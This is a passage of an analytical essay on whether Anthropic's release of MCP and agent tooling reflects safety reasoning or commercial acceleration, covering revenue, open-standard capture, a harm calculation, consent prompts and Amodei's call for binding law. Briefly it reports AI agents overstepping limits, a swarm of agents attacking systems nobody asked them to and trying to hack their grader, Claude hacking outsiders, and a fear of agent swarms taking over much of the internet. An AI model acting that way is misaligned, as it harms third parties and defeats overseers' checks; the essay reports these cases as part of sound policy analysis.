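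The solution is to settle early only what would be hard to add later, and to leave the method of approval open. A consent field in each tool call would fit this approach if it recorded whether a person, a standing permission or an automatic reviewer had approved the call. Business customers could then refuse calls that nobody had reviewed, and the field would have worked equally well before and after Anthropic changed its mind about approval prompts.

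## The charge that the argument excuses commercial acceleration

Anthropic's move away from approval prompts may protect people better, but it also suits Anthropic's business. MCP served both purposes too, since it came with consent rules and made Claude more useful to anyone with a calendar or a database. Critics can fairly ask whether safety reasoning ever leads Anthropic to do something a growing company wouldn't have done anyway.

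The strongest version of the charge is that Anthropic gave away a connector that made its own models more useful, and worded the consent rules so loosely that rivals could adopt the connector without following them. On this view, Anthropic left login security for later but described the release as a way to design security in once. Agents spread faster and Anthropic earned more, and the norm-setting argument would have supported the release whatever the rules contained.

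The charge combines three claims: that Anthropic's motive is commercial, that building the infrastructure makes agents develop faster, and that the argument can justify any release. Each could be true without the others, since a company can write good rules for commercial reasons or do harm despite sincere motives.

Few critics apply the charge to agent tooling. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026), Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, made it against AI labs in general and didn't mention agents. He said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race itself, saying they had stalled binding rules instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law.

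Some critics within the AI safety field argue that Anthropic's founders have sped up AI while presenting the work as safety. They say that ten years ago, a list of projects to avoid would probably have included connecting an agent to the internet and building one that writes code by itself. Others focus on Anthropic's governance and doubt that its promises would survive pressure from investors.

### The commercial motive

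Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs people to use much more AI, and agents are an obvious way to increase that use. These figures don't show how much of the revenue depends on MCP.

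In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a $30 trillion market. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and this objection would apply even to a company with perfect intentions.

Anthropic doesn't deny that its motives are mixed. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of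 the board. This structure protects the directors from shareholders who want faster growth, but the directors still decide how much money to give up for safety.

A mixed motive doesn't make an argument false. Google had a commercial reason to promote encrypted browsing, and people's browsing became safer anyway. Motive matters most when outsiders can't check a company's claims. For example, Anthropic recommends its own reviewed connectors without publishing figures on how much safer they are.

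Some of Anthropic's staff have answered their critics directly. One who joined in 2021 wrote that they would have quit if they agreed with the criticism, and that before joining they had written down conditions under which they would leave. They said their pay would not count as a reason to stay. This is decent evidence of one employee's sincerity, but the employee relied on information that outsiders can't see.

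Another reply is that customers want safety, so caution increases profit. Jack Clark made this point when he remarked that safer technology makes more money. In an example from Axios, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. In the following days, Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's App Store download charts. But within hours of the department's decision, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, so the public's approval did not stop a rival from taking the work.

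This reply also undermines the argument it is meant to defend. If profit and safety always coincided, a company that cared only about profit would write the same consent rules, and it wouldn't matter whether a safety-focused lab wrote them first. Premise 3 depends on there being cases where the two conflict and the lab chooses safety.

### Open standards and the fastest product

A company can give a standard away and still benefit from it commercially. When Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a TechCrunch reporter observed that one company's product could still become the default because it shipped fastest or gained the most users. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* develops this worry by comparing MCP with Android.

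Android's basic software is open, so any phone maker can use it. But a maker that wanted Google Maps, YouTube or the Play Store had to install all of Google's apps and make some of Google's services the defaults. Many other companies' apps also came to rely on Google's services. Google therefore controlled most Android phones without closing the standard. In 2018, the European Union fined Google €4.34 billion for these practices.

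Something similar could happen with MCP through the applications that use it. A few days before the donation, Anthropic released features that help an agent find and use tools more efficiently, but added them to its developer kit rather than the protocol. Even according to the critique, Anthropic probably didn't intend to gain an advantage this way. The critique's other main example is OpenAI, whose Responses API runs the whole agent on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's search tool runs there too, while a call to an outside MCP server has to travel out and back. Developers who want a fast product may therefore prefer OpenAI's tools, even though OpenAI supports the open standard.

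Jim Zemlin, who leads the Linux Foundation, replied that a product can dominate an open project on merit. He gave the example of Kubernetes, a program for running software across many machines. The companies have also shared a good deal so far. After OpenAI added its own way for outside apps to appear inside ChatGPT, researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic helped propose a common version for MCP.

The critique is fairly weak evidence about Anthropic's motive, because OpenAI may gain as much from MCP as Anthropic does. It is a stronger objection to premise 4, because developers and users mostly judge merit by speed and convenience, and the host decides whether to ask for consent. If the fastest product wins partly by asking for consent less often, its defaults become the industry's practice whatever the specification recommends.

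### Faster agents

Amodei (2026) concedes part of the charge about acceleration in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy. He also insists that "race to the top" never meant rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

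Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is running both races at once and drawing its rivals into both. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate. Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy partly works for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading.

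That debate is about models, but MCP raises the same issue. Anthropic's defenders could say that acceleration matters less than who does the work. If everyone who worries about agents refused to build connectors, people who worry less would design all of them. This is a serious point about MCP, which two engineers started. It would be stronger if the likely alternative had been clearly worse, but OpenAI was already asking ChatGPT users to confirm consequential actions a year before MCP existed.

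### An illustrative calculation

How much acceleration could good rules make up for? Suppose that new tooling raises agent use by a fraction *a*. A share *f* of that use follows the tooling's safety rules, which cut the harm there by a fraction *r*. Average harm per action then falls to 1 − *fr* of what it was, and total harm changes by the factor

(1 + *a*)(1 − *fr*).

Total harm stays the same when agent use grows by *a* = *fr* / (1 − *fr*), where *f* is the share of use that follows the rules and *r* is the fraction by which the rules cut harm in that share. If half of all use follows the rules and they cut harm by 40%, average harm per use falls to 80% of its old level, and 25% growth in use cancels the benefit. If only a tenth of use follows the rules, average harm falls to 96%, and growth of about 4% cancels it.

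Those inputs are invented. The first and last values of *r* in the table below are based on Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, assuming that a safeguard reduces harm by the share of dangerous commands it stops.

| Cut in harm where the rules apply | Growth that cancels the gain if 10% of use follows them | Growth that cancels it if 50% does |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, the testers' refusal rate | 1.4% | 7.3% |
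| 40%, an invented figure | 4.2% | 25% |
| 89%, the automatic reviewer's rate | 9.8% | 80% |

Approval prompts alone could therefore offset only a small amount of extra use. Downloads of MCP's software kits quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026. Downloads exaggerate use, and much of the growth in agents would have happened without MCP, but the protocol would pass the thresholds in the first row even if it caused only a small part of that growth. The right value of *f* is also lower than it may appear, since it should include only use that follows the rules because of MCP. That excludes the confirmation prompts ChatGPT already had.

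The calculation compares MCP with a world that has no shared standard, which may be unfair to Anthropic. Suppose that without MCP, another company's standard would have raised agent use by 20% and had no safety rules. If MCP raised use by 40%, and half of that total use followed rules that cut harm by 40%, total harm would be 12% higher than with no standard, compared with 20% higher under the rival's. Anthropic would then have been right to release MCP. But if the rival's standard had included rules as effective as MCP's, total harm would have been 4% lower than with no standard, and releasing MCP would have made things worse. The result depends heavily on what OpenAI or Google would have written, which nobody knows.

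If MCP only brought forward growth that would have happened a year later, the extra harm ends once the world without MCP would have caught up, while a good rule could go on protecting people. This supports Anthropic's case on logins, where the rules have become stricter, more than its case on consent. But Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. By that reasoning, bringing agents forward by a year adds a risk that the formula leaves out.

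Averages also obscure rare catastrophes. If a million agent actions cause $1 million of ordinary damage and carry a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected cost of the disaster is $10 million, ten times the ordinary damage. Rules that cut ordinary damage by 40% but did nothing about the disaster would reduce expected harm by less than 4%. If half of all use followed those rules, growth in use of about 2% would cancel the benefit.

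Amodei describes an incident that fits this worry, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Harm of that kind depends on how capable the agents are and how well they work together, so multiplying the average harm per action by the number of actions won't predict it.

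### An argument that fits any release

A company can use the reasoning behind MCP to justify almost any product, by saying that someone else will build it soon, that early habits last, and that a careful developer should therefore go first. Anthropic released computer use while its model was weak, arguing that the problems would be easier to handle before the stakes rose. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. By this reasoning, a company should release a weak model early and a strong one to keep up, which leaves it little guidance about when to hold back.

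The best defence is that the argument rests on five factual premises, any of which could be false. It wouldn't support a release if nobody else was close to building the product, or if rivals could adopt the tooling without the rules. Applied strictly, it would have been a reason to change MCP before launch, since the designers knew that the protocol couldn't enforce consent. But Anthropic set out the fuller safety case only long after the release, which weakens this defence.

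Anthropic kept its first chatbot private in 2022 and delayed the release of Claude Mythos, a more powerful model, in 2026. So the company does sometimes hold models back, but neither decision concerned tools for connecting agents.

### Signs of sincerity

Motives are hard to see, so it is better to look for behaviour that a company making excuses would avoid. The clearest example is accepting a commercial cost for the sake of a rule. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of AI safety, challenged Anthropic with nine complaints, including $500 billion in computing deals and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's answer, in which he called the deals and research spending ordinary business and listed costs that Anthropic had accepted for safety. It had supported a California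 AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, filtered biology requests aggressively, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive but thinks that other pressures forced Anthropic to make several of them.

In a newer example, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares still rose about 8% in early trading on the day he announced the delay (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). They may have risen for other reasons, and a company can lose customers because of a delay even if its shares go up.

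Cases where Anthropic gave something up for a rule about agents are much harder to find. The limited trials of Claude in Chrome and the hardware standard probably delayed some sales, though competitors also released their products in stages. With MCP, Anthropic chose the wording that was least demanding for host makers, and it refused to restrict the commands that the software kits can run. Anthropic gave up some control by donating the protocol, but it also stood to benefit from a shared standard because it had fewer users than its main rival.

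A sincere company should also be willing to say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic once did this fairly firmly in its scaling policy. According to Axios, in the 2026 version Anthropic promises to delay dangerous models only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic did not state in MCP's announcement or first specification what level of incidents or broken rules would make it reconsider the protocol.

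Anthropic does better at publishing evidence against its own rules, as in its submission to NIST and its experiment with approval prompts, though the experiment also helped it promote auto mode. Its record on incidents is more mixed. Calvin complained, among other things, about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later retreated from the letter, and Amodei accepted that it could have handled the matter better.

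By these tests, the charge of rationalisation is too strong for Anthropic's work on models but still largely unanswered for its work on agent tooling. Companies often fail such tests through haste or optimism, so the result doesn't show that anyone was dishonest.

### Amodei's call for binding law

A company that uses safety as an excuse would also be unlikely to ask for laws that slow it down. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves AI models. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the other steps depend on other companies and governments.

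Agents are one reason he changed his mind. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet act coherently as agents, so researchers would have had little to study. That explanation is awkward for Anthropic, which has spent the years since helping to turn models into agents. The company could answer that the same work produced the systems researchers now need to study.

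In November, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a power to control the pace of frontier development. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Parekh points out that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the legal wait would be roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic's own.

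These proposals are arguably consistent with what Anthropic has always said. It hoped from the start that governments would turn voluntary policies into law, and in June 2026 Amodei was already complaining in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The plan for evaluators even followed the pattern he hopes for, since Anthropic adopted it first and, he reports, a White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

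They are also a concession that setting an example isn't enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that it will do little more than host evaluators unless the whole industry slows down, and that its business plan depends on using AI to improve AI. The prisoner's dilemma Amodei described to TIME explains why. Rivals may copy a practice that attracts recruits or customers, but a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors. Both readings seem largely right. Anthropic has wanted regulation for years, and it now wants it for something the race to the top was never likely to deliver.

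Asking for a law is a good test only if the law would have some force. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices leaked, and critics objected that it would override important state laws and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill shows politicians what it would settle for. Amodei's November essay took a firmer line on state law, so the criticism may have had some effect.

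None of the five parts of his proposed law specifically covers when an agent must ask its user before acting. Anthropic was wary of outside standards for individual products when it wrote to NIST about agents in March. It has asked governments to step in where its example couldn't slow the industry down, but it hasn't asked them to help spread the consent rules in MCP, which its example also failed to do.
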